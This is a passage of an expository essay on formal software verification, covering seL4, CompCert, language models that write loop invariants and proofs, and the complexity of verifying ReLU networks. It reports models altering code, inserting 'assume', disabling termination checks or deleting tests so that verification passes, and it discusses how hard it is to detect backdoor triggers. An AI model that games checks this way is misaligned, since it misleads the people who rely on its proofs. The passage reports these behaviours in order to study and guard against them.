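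The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel in the proof assistant Isabelle. The most abstract states what each operation does. For example, its scheduler, which decides what runs next, may pick any thread that is ready, or an idle thread that does nothing. The second adds algorithms and data structures, so its scheduler searches one queue per priority level, starting with the highest. The third is the C code, translated into Isabelle's logic.

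A detailed description *refines* an abstract one if the abstract one allows everything that the detailed one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that says when a detailed state s represents an abstract state σ. They then showed, for every kind of step, that

$$R(\sigma, s)\ \text{and}\ s \to s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma \to \sigma'\ \text{and}\ R(\sigma', s')\ \text{for some } \sigma'.$$

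For every step the detailed kernel takes, the abstract kernel can take a matching one, and by induction the same holds for runs of any length. The team proved that the second description refines the first and that the C code refines the second, so the C code also refines the first.

The step-by-step argument needs invariants, because it can fail in states that never occur. The scheduler's queues, for instance, repeat information that is also in the records of the threads. A search of the queues finds the right thread only if the two agree, so the team had to prove that they always do. Altogether they proved more than 150 invariants, which they sort into four kinds:

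- Memory invariants. No two kernel objects overlap.
- Typing invariants. If a reference is supposed to lead to a thread's record, there is a valid thread record at that address.
- Data-structure invariants. In a list whose entries point both forwards and backwards, every backward pointer leads to the entry before.
- Algorithmic invariants. If somebody holds the right to reply to a thread, that thread is waiting for a reply.

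A type-safe programming language would have guaranteed part of the first two kinds. The algorithmic invariants are particular to seL4, and they took most of the effort. Some of them justify a shortcut the kernel takes when it reuses memory. Before reusing a region, the kernel must establish that no references remain to old objects there. Searching the whole memory would be slow, so the kernel uses a tree of *capabilities*, which are tokens that give a program the right to use an object. The tree records which capability came from which, and the kernel only checks that the capability for the region has no descendants.

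Here is a simplified version of the proof that this is enough. Any object that refers to other objects has a capability somewhere, and a capability for an object inside the region must be a descendant of the region's own capability. So if the region's capability has no descendants, the objects in the region refer to nothing. The designers also made references symmetric, so that if x refers to y, then y contains a reference through which the kernel can find x. Since the objects in the region contain no references, nothing refers to them either. An automatic analyser would have had trouble guessing this argument, but the designers had relied on something like it when they wrote the shortcut.

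The proof, including general libraries and generated parts, is 200,000 lines of Isabelle text. It took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can use and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The first refinement step, between the two specifications, took 8 person-years, and the second took less than 3. In the first step, 80% of the effort went into invariants and 20% into matching the two specifications. So invariants account for more than half of the 11 person-years, though the figures don't separate finding them from proving them.

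#### A kernel designed for proof

An invariant about global data takes a lot of work to prove because every part of the kernel that could disturb the data has to preserve it. The designers therefore tried to keep such disturbances rare. They moved device drivers and decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel. The kernel runs on a single processor core with interrupts mostly switched off, and checks for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points. As a result, the proof does not have to cover what might happen between any two instructions.

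*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes another such decision, which was to split most kernel operations into two phases. The first checks the arguments and the caller's rights without changing any data, so it is easy to prove that it preserves the invariants. The second makes the changes and cannot fail, so neither the code nor the proof has to handle undoing a half-finished operation. The global data at the top level consists of five arrays, two integers and four pointers.

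The designers first wrote the kernel in Haskell, which requires programmers to make side effects explicit. A tool translated this prototype into the second description in Isabelle. To make the kernel fast, the team then rewrote it by hand in C, using a restricted part of the language. They banned taking the address of a local variable, because the proof tools assume that local variables are separate from the rest of memory. They also banned `goto`, calls through function pointers, and `switch` statements in which one case runs into the next. They used unions, which let one piece of memory hold values of different types, only in a controlled form that their own tool generated.

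The proof also changed the kernel. The first refinement step led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them corrected errors, and the rest made the proof more convenient. Before the second step began in earnest, testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144, and the team made 54 changes to the code only to make the proof easier. Most of the 144 were simple slips, such as checking for the wrong value when querying the hardware for a waiting interrupt. Many could still have crashed the kernel or opened it to attack.

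The cost of re-verification after a change shows how much the proof depends on the design. Klein and colleagues report four cases:

| Change | Extent | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | small, with no visible effect | low, roughly proportional to the change |
| A system call that combines existing ones | one day to design and write | less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years, 32% of the earlier proof effort |
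| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about one person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

A reply capability lets a program that receives a message answer the sender once. The kernel creates it when it delivers the message and deletes it after use. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this. The team now had to prove those conditions in many new places. Where some were false, the team had to treat special cases separately or alter invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The amount of code is a poor measure of this effort, which was large because the change broke assumptions that the rest of the design relied on.

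Because of the finished proof, many properties of the abstract specification carry over to the C code automatically. Klein and colleagues later used this to prove that programs running on seL4 cannot change data without authorisation. This proof took 7.4 person-months, which they estimate to be a tenth of the effort that a direct proof about the C code would have required.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving automatically that the machine code matches the C code. According to the seL4 project, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional-correctness defect in the verified code. In the same period, people found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and small ones in every kind of unverified code that the verified versions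 rely on.

### CompCert and a test with random programs

Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, provide a more direct test of what a proof achieves. CompCert is a compiler for a large part of C. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes its proof in Rocq, then called Coq. The proof establishes that if CompCert produces machine code from a program that does nothing undefined, the code behaves as the program prescribes. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 76% are correctness proof.

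The needs of proof also shaped much of CompCert's structure. CompCert translates a program in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Many of these languages differ only slightly, but keeping them separate made the proofs easier. Leroy wrote the verified parts in a style that never modifies data in place, so that he could reason about them directly in Rocq. One step assigns the program's variables to the processor's few registers. Two variables whose values the program needs at the same time must not share a register. The method for finding a good assignment is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unverified and instead proved the correctness of a small program that checks each assignment. If the check fails, compilation stops.

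In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith generates only programs that have a single meaning under the C standard, so if the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. For example, one widely distributed version of GCC incorrectly compiled a function that compares 1 with 255, so 1 came out as the larger number.

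In CompCert, the silent errors were in a part of the front end that the proof did not cover. Yang and colleagues also found that the formal description of the processor lacked a limit on the size of one number in an instruction, so CompCert could generate an invalid instruction, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected. After repairs, they tested the early 2011 version for six years of processor time and found no wrong code, which they could not say of any other compiler.

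CompCert was also simpler than its competitors. Leroy calls its methods textbook technology from the early 1990s, and on his small set of benchmarks the code it generated ran 12% slower than GCC's at the second optimisation level. This simplicity could explain part of the difference in errors. But Csmith found wrong-code errors in the unverified part of CompCert's front end, which suggests that the proof helped prevent errors in the parts it covered.

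Csmith continued to find faults of another kind. In a comment on Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer mentions missing cases in versions 2.0 and 2.1 that made the back end stop with an internal error. These faults do not contradict CompCert's correctness theorem, which only covers the code that the compiler produces. Leroy notes that a compiler that always reports failure would also count as verified.

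### How people chose the programs

These cases prove that people can verify substantial software, but we can't infer from them how much of the world's software could be verified with similar effort. The seL4 team designed a kernel for proof and changed it when the proof became difficult, and Leroy wrote CompCert together with its proof. The Astrée team had less freedom, because they could not ask for changes to the Airbus code or even see the diagrams behind it. But they chose a family of programs with no recursion and no dynamic memory, and then designed the analyser for those programs.

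Klein and colleagues list several less fortunate projects in their 2014 paper. In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the implementation proofs. The simplifications made for the proof slowed the kernel by a factor of ten. The German project Verisoft accepted a slowdown of about a hundred times. Its successor set out to verify Hyper-V, a commercial Microsoft product that lets several operating systems share a machine, but abandoned that proof and verified a small, idealised program instead.

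Case studies also can't show exactly how much each feature of the code contributed. No one has tried to verify a version of seL4 written without regard for proof, or run Astrée on the Airbus program with its blocks scrambled. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 came closest to an experiment, since the team, the tools and nearly all of the code stayed the same. But the team knew the kernel and its invariants well by then, so repairing the proof may have been less work for them than for outsiders.

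Klein and colleagues left multiprocessor machines out of the original seL4 proof because reasoning about simultaneous execution is much harder. The seL4 project still lists the multicore version among the mature but unverified configurations in which people have found defects.

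## Experiments with invariants and proofs written by language models

The people who verified seL4 knew why its design worked, and the Astrée team found the invariant for digital filters by studying examples by hand. These cases can't show whether a proof needs a person who understands the program or only the structure that people left in the code. Language models help distinguish these possibilities because a model that finds an invariant did not design the program and has only the program's text and whatever it learned from other texts.

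### Guess-and-check

Most experiments with invariants use a method called *guess-and-check*, which is older than language models:

1. The model reads the program and the assertion to prove, and proposes an invariant.
2. A verification tool generates the three checks from Hoare's rule (on entry, through the loop body and at the exit) and passes them to a solver.
3. If the solver proves all three, the assertion is true. Otherwise the tool reports the failure and the model tries again.

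Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, illustrate the method with nearly the same program as Miné's octagon example, in which a variable a moves up or down by 1, m times. Here j counts the steps from 1, and the claim is that a ends between −m and m. The model they asked, ChatGPT-4o, proposed the invariant

$$-(j-1) \le a \le j-1 \quad\text{and}\quad j \ge 1.$$

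This is true on entry, and every pass preserves it, but the exit check fails. When the loop ends, we know that `j` is greater than `m`, but without an upper limit on `j`, we can't conclude anything useful about `a`.

When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariant was correct but too weak, it replaced the first part with −m ≤ a ≤ m. That is the claim itself, and it fails the check of the loop body because a step up from a = m leads to m + 1. Their tool, LORIS, gives more precise feedback by prompting the model for a step-by-step proof of the failed check. It then uses a model to translate the steps into logical formulas and a solver to test each one. Here the proof assumed that j = m + 1 when the loop ends, which does not follow from j > m. After LORIS reported this gap, the model added j ≤ m + 1, and all three checks succeeded.

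*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses concrete states as feedback instead. In the loop from the theory section, which counts x and y up to 100, the candidate invariant x ≤ 100 fails the exit check on the state x = 100, y = 0, so the next candidate must exclude that state. If an entry check fails, the next candidate must include the state on which it failed. A failure in the loop body can be fixed in two ways. The candidate "x and y are both between 0 and 100" fails at x = 50, y = 100, so the next candidate must either exclude that state or include both it and the state that follows.

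In LimICE, the language model proposes simple comparisons, and an ordinary search program combines them into candidates. LimICE keeps every candidate that passes the entry and body checks, and later candidates may rely on it. If the language model makes no further progress, an older learning method tries to supply the missing part.

### Why a wrong guess does no harm

The three checks reject a wrong invariant whoever proposed it, and a proof assistant likewise rejects invalid steps in longer proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proof scripts one of the best applications for language models because a model can try again when the proof assistant rejects its proof.

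This protection works only if the model cannot change what the checker has to prove. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) studies programs in Dafny, a language with built-in annotations and a verifier. Earlier tools let a model reproduce the whole program with annotations added, and models sometimes altered the code so that it would pass verification. In one case, a model changed `b := a+1` to `b := a`. Verifying the altered program proves nothing about the original. DafnyPro strips the annotations from the model's output and rejects the output unless the remaining code is identical to the original.

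Dafny also has an `assume` statement, whose condition the verifier accepts without proof. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had to stop models from using `assume`, switching off the termination check, or deleting tests.

### Results on small programs

The main results of the three tools are:

| Tool | Test programs | Solved |
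|---|---|---|
| LORIS | 460 C programs | 445 (97%) |
| LORIS | 50 non-linear C programs | 47 (94%) |
| LimICE | 367 linear problems | 349 (95%) |
| LimICE | 50 non-linear problems | 47 (94%) |
| DafnyPro | 782 Dafny programs (DafnyBench) | 86% |

LORIS used GPT-4.1 and DafnyPro used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what is now possible.

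The non-linear problems involve products of variables, as in the invariant y = x(x + 1)/2, which octagons and polyhedra cannot express. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, no tool without a language model solved more than 20 of the 50 non-linear problems or 263 of the 367 linear ones. The quality of the language model matters more on the non-linear problems. With a small model of 7 billion parameters, LimICE still solved 326 linear problems but only 32 non-linear ones.

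DafnyPro's score depends partly on eight hints that an expert wrote, which apply to many programs. One hint states that a list equals the part of itself that runs from its first entry to its last. Dafny's verifier often fails to use such facts. The hints added about 10 percentage points on DafnyBench, but Banerjee and colleagues found that a language model can also extract hints by comparing failed attempts with correct solutions.

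DafnyPro was tested on programs with specifications that people had already written. Faria and colleagues also removed the specifications from 110 programs, leaving only the code, comments in English and some tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, run in parallel, produced annotations that the verifier accepted for 98.2% of the programs after at most eight rounds of repair. Without feedback from the verifier, the same pair solved 57.3% within five attempts. In that setting, Opus 4.5 alone solved 51.8%, and GPT-4, from 2023, solved 29.1%. The verifier's error messages and the extra attempts together raised the success rate by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 22.7 points from two and a half years of progress in models.

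All these programs are small. LORIS handles programs with a single loop, and the programs in Faria and colleagues' set average 23 lines of code. More than half of that set still needed additional assertions or lemmas to help the verifier, and the models had disproportionate difficulty with these. Such tests also barely measure the difficulty of verifying a large system like seL4, where one badly chosen invariant could break many proofs.

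### Proofs about whole libraries

By the autumn of 2026, models were verifying much more than single loops. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. A fuzz test is a small program that takes any string of bytes and passes it to a library.

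The project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, as the Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Fuzzing can show that a test succeeds on the inputs tried so far, but each specification requires it to succeed on every input of up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the number of tests at 239. For each one, Claude had to prove that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The size limit makes the number of possible inputs finite, but that number has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could try them all.

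The proofs are about compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, so they do not rely on the compiler being correct. They total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof is far shorter, at 200,000 lines, but proves much more about what the program does.

Some of the claims were false at first because the libraries contained bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version. The proofs don't cover errors caused by several threads running at once, loading other libraries at run time, or faulty hardware.

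In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Their proofs go beyond the absence of crashes and cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. People guided an AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then searched for the proofs on their own. The result is about 6.5 million lines of proof in the proof assistant Lean. It rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions.

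### When the specification is weak or wrong

An error in those 26,000 lines could make the other 6.5 million prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

A specification can be correct and still require very little. A program that exits at once without reading its input never crashes, so it satisfies any specification that only forbids crashes. This matters when a model patches a library before verifying it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities and found a low rate of success. Some patches fixed only part of the vulnerability, and others subtly changed what the software did. A proof that the library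 never crashes would rule out a patch that still allows a crash, but not one that makes the library return wrong results. The study did not examine the patches to the 123 libraries, so it doesn't show how often this happened there.

One remedy is to specify what the output should be. In the same project with Theorem, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib conforms to the published standard. Most code has no such standard, and Faria and colleagues use tests to catch specifications that are too weak. Suppose a method searches a sorted list for x and should return its position, or −1 if x is absent. A model might write the postcondition "if the result is a position in the list, the entry there is x". A method that always returns −1 satisfies this. Dafny checks the tests using only the specification, not the method's code. It cannot prove from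 this postcondition that a search for 1 in the list 1, 4, 4, 6 returns the first position, so it rejects the specification. A weak specification may still pass all the tests, because they cover only some cases.

The proof may also cover less of the software than its users assume. *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) discusses lean-zip, an implementation of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that a fuzzing campaign then ran lean-zip 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code. The campaign found two bugs outside the part the proofs cover, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run.

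Sometimes the proof is about a copy of the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, in Lean. By November 2026 they had covered 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. Lean checks the proofs about the copies, but the only evidence that each copy matches the original comes from tests on tens of thousands of inputs. The method still led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

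### How far the results generalise

A machine can evidently replace the person who supplies an invariant or a proof, at least for code that people designed or that resembles such code. It is less clear which features of the code its success depends on. Claude and DeepMind's agents proved properties of compiled code, which lacks comments, variable names and most information about types. But compiled code keeps much of the underlying algorithm, and the agents could have used the source code as a guide, since it is public for all these libraries. A cleaner experiment would scramble a program's structure while preserving its behaviour, and measure how the success rate changes.

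Memorisation could explain some of the results on small programs. Faria and colleagues took 85 of their 110 programs from a collection based on a widely used benchmark. They also wrote new programs to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training, but only 10. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the libsignal proofs, because they were the first to connect the security of a widely used cryptographic protocol to its unmodified code.

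Even a perfect guesser could not always find a short proof, because some provable properties of programs have only long ones. No formula can give an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof for every provable claim about a program. If one did, an algorithm could find out whether any claim about a program has a proof by checking all texts up to that length, and no algorithm can do this for every claim.

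People rarely write programs like that on purpose, because they usually need some idea of why their code works to write it. The experiments use code written with this understanding, so their success rates do not measure how often an arbitrary computation has a short invariant. Training a neural network requires no such understanding, because the optimisation procedure only has to reduce the error. We need experiments on networks themselves to find out whether the resulting weights allow short proofs.

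## Theory of fixed neural networks: decidable but hard

No designer can supply an invariant for a trained network, but many questions about a fixed network are decidable, which is an advantage over programs in a general-purpose language. The usual verification question is whether any input in an allowed set leads to an output in a forbidden set, where both sets are defined by linear inequalities. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can always answer this question correctly, but it may take far too long.

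### One linear program per activation pattern

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either *on*, and outputs its weighted sum, or *off*, and outputs zero. The list of these states is the input's *activation pattern*. The network computes the same linear formula for all inputs that share a pattern.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units, whose weights look as if they came from training:

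$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; -0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\; 1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2),$$

$$y = 0.24h_1 + 0.84h_2 + 0.97h_3 + 0.07.$$

The output is 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so the network seems to return roughly the larger of its two inputs. Suppose the specification requires the output to be within 1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 100. Three units allow eight patterns, but the sum in the first unit is never negative for these inputs, so we can treat that unit as always on. Four patterns remain:

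| Second unit | Third unit | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₂ < x₁ < 11.3x₂ | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 |
| on | off | x₁ ≤ x₂, not both zero | −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07 |
| off | on | x₁ ≥ 11.3x₂, not both zero | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 |
| off | off | both zero | 0.07 |

Within each row, a violation is a solution to a list of linear inequalities. Finding a solution, or establishing that none exists, is *linear programming*, and known algorithms do it in time polynomial in the length of the list. In the first two rows, the output is never wrong by more than 0.69. In the third row, the input (100, 0) gives 107.9, which violates the specification. None of the three test inputs revealed this violation, and we found it without knowing what any of the weights were for.

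The same method works for every ReLU network, because n units have at most 2<sup>n</sup> patterns. But 2<sup>n</sup> grows quickly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allow 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A computer that solved a trillion linear programs per second would need more than 10<sup>70</sup> years to check every pattern.

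Most of these patterns never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit that depends on the number of inputs. With d inputs and k hidden layers of n units each, the number of regions on which the network is linear grows at most like n<sup>kd</sup>. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the limit is about 50<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>51</sup>. That is far less than 10<sup>90</sup> but still too many to enumerate.

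A verifier can also rule out many patterns at once by proving that a unit is always on or always off for the allowed inputs, as we did for the first unit in the example. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how the Reluplex algorithm does this. It first ignores the ReLU constraints and uses the linear part of the problem to derive bounds on the units' sums, which often fix a unit's state. Reluplex tries both states only when it has to. The problem is easy if only a few units remain undecided, but on some networks no known method avoids exponential work.

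### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The evidence for this comes from *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula consists of *clauses* joined by "and", and each clause joins variables or their negations by "or". For example, "(a or b) and not a" is satisfiable because a = false and b = true makes both clauses true, but "a and not a" is not satisfiable. With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> choices, and no algorithm is known to avoid exponential time on every formula.

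Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, translates any such formula into a ReLU network that counts satisfied clauses. The network has one input z for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each variable a, it computes one value for a and one for "not a":

$$v_a = 2\max(0,\, z - \tfrac12) - 2\max(0,\, z - 1), \qquad v_{\text{not } a} = 2\max(0,\, \tfrac12 - z) - 2\max(0,\, -z).$$

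For each clause, the network adds up the values of its parts and cuts the sum off at 1. The output is the total over all clauses. On inputs that are all 0 or 1, this is exactly the number of clauses that are true. For "a and not a", which has two clauses, the values are:

| Input z | Value of "a" | Value of "not a" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
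| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output stays at 1 for inputs below 0 or above 1, and no choice of values makes both clauses true, so the output never reaches 2. For "(a or b) and not a", the output reaches 2 when a is 0 and b is 1.

Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot produce a higher output than inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose we round every input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 going to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all its parts already had the value 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing to the original output. Every other clause contributed at most 1, so the original output is at most the number of clauses that are true after rounding. If the formula has m clauses, the output therefore exceeds m − ½ for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

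For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network needs only 4n + 2m + 1 units, so a program can build it quickly. A fast verifier that was always right about ReLU networks could therefore be used to solve satisfiability quickly.

### Finding a violation and certifying safety

In complexity theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check. For satisfiability, the certificate is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. An *NP-complete* problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and most complexity theorists believe that it has no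 fast algorithm.

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that finding a violating input for a ReLU network is NP-complete. The result is correct, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proofs of both NP-hardness and membership in NP (*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, 2022). For membership, Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate without showing that its numbers can be written in polynomially many bits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per unit and leaves only a linear program to solve. Their argument also implies that if a violating input exists, a short one does too.

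The other gap was that a small network in the original proof, meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, also accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that works, though Wurm's rounding argument makes such a test unnecessary. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers can grow.

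Certifying safety means proving that no violating input exists. This problem is *co-NP-complete*, which means that its "no" answers have short certificates and that it is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once, but a proof of safety has to rule out every pattern. If NP and co-NP are different classes, as most complexity theorists believe, then for any proof method whose proofs can be checked quickly, there are safe networks whose shortest proofs grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the network.

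### Sontag's theorem and harder questions

A theorem that Eduardo Sontag published in 1985, long before anyone verified neural networks, gives upper limits on the difficulty of many such questions. It concerns statements about real numbers that use only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. Wurm points out that we can describe a ReLU network completely in these terms. A unit with sum z and output y satisfies

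$$(z \ge 0 \text{ and } y = z) \quad\text{or}\quad (z < 0 \text{ and } y = 0),$$

and joining these conditions for all units gives a formula whose length is proportional to the size of the network. A property of the network then becomes a statement that begins with "there is an input x such that" or "for all inputs x", or with several such phrases in a row.

Sontag proved that the difficulty depends on how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. Each alternation raises the problem by one level in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of complexity classes whose first level consists of NP and co-NP. Wurm's paper places several questions about ReLU networks on this ladder:

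| Question | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some allowed input give a forbidden output? | there is an x | NP-complete |
| Does every allowed input give a permitted output? | for all x | co-NP-complete |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | for all x | co-NP-complete |
| Does raising one input never lower the output? | for all x and x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Does some trigger force a chosen class on every input? | there is a t such that for all x | complete for the second level |

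The last question is about backdoors. Someone who tampers with the training data can make a network choose a particular class whenever the input carries a *trigger*, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, and behave normally otherwise. A robustness verifier can check whether a given patch has this effect on every image. Finding out whether any such patch exists also requires a search over possible patches.

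Wurm uses the clause-counting network to prove that this search is hard. Some variables of a formula represent the patch, the others represent the rest of the image, and the network outputs the target class whenever the count is below m − ½. For the formula "u and v", with u as the patch, setting u to 0 is a trigger because the count cannot reach 2 for any v. In general, a trigger is a setting of the patch that makes the rest of the formula unsatisfiable. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard complete problem for the second level of the hierarchy. A polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier therefore cannot always determine whether a network has a trigger, unless the hierarchy collapses to a low level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

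The proof requires each pixel of the patch to take one of finitely many values. If u can be any real number, setting it to ½ makes both "u" and "not u" count as false in the network, so the network can appear to have a trigger even when no assignment of 0s and 1s works. Wurm suggests this may be one reason detectors that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. It is an open question whether the continuous version is as hard.

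#### Uncertain weights

Sontag's theorem applies only if the weights are known constants. Faults in memory can change stored weights, and chips that compute with analogue signals reproduce them only approximately. We may therefore want to know whether errors within a given tolerance could cause a forbidden output. If a network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight v and then by a weight w, and both weights are uncertain, its output v·w is a product of two unknowns, which linear arithmetic cannot express.

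Wurm proves that this question is complete for the class ∃ℝ, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class contains NP and is not known to lie inside the polynomial hierarchy. The result holds even for networks without ReLU units, which could be checked with a single linear program if the weights were known. The problem also remains as hard when the tolerance shrinks like any fixed power of the number of weights. The proof requires weights that the network uses in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight occurs only once.

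The question is still decidable when the weights are uncertain, because Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about addition and multiplication of real numbers is true. But existing verifiers that rely on linear programming cannot handle uncertain weights just by treating them as additional variables.

### Random noise in the weights

The clause-counting network's difficulty may depend on its carefully chosen weights, such as 2 and −2. Trained weights are not this neat. The simplex method in linear programming is a well-known precedent. It takes exponential time on some artificial problems but is fast in practice, and Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by proving that small random changes to any problem make the method fast on average.

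In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2<sup>−11</sup>, about 0.0005. The paper proves that no verifier that is always right can have a polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every such network, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

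The proof depends on a wide margin between the network's outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. In Wurm's network, the two may differ by a single clause, and in a large network the combined noise of all the weights could hide that difference. Soltanalian instead uses formulas with m clauses that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Johan Håstad proved that telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. In Soltanalian's network, the highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but more slowly, so the probability that it changes the answer is at most e<sup>−m/8</sup>.

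The theorem shows that noise does not erase a hard formula from a network built to encode it, so irregular weights alone do not make a network easy to verify. Training might not produce anything like such a formula. Soltanalian notes that the result does not predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks, or rule out fast algorithms for networks that training has given a special structure.

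### Finite arithmetic and smooth units

The results so far assume that the units compute with exact real numbers. Computers round, so a property proved for exact numbers may not hold for the network that runs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification remains NP-complete with finite arithmetic when specifications are made of linear inequalities.

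The problem becomes harder if the specification can refer to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the question. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that it is then hard for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Alsmann and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a fixed length. One reason is that it takes only seven digits to specify arithmetic with a million bits, so a violating input may be too long to serve as a short certificate. If the network's weights are already in the chosen arithmetic, the problem is NP-complete even for specifications about bits.

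Changing the units has a more fundamental effect. Some networks use the sigmoid function

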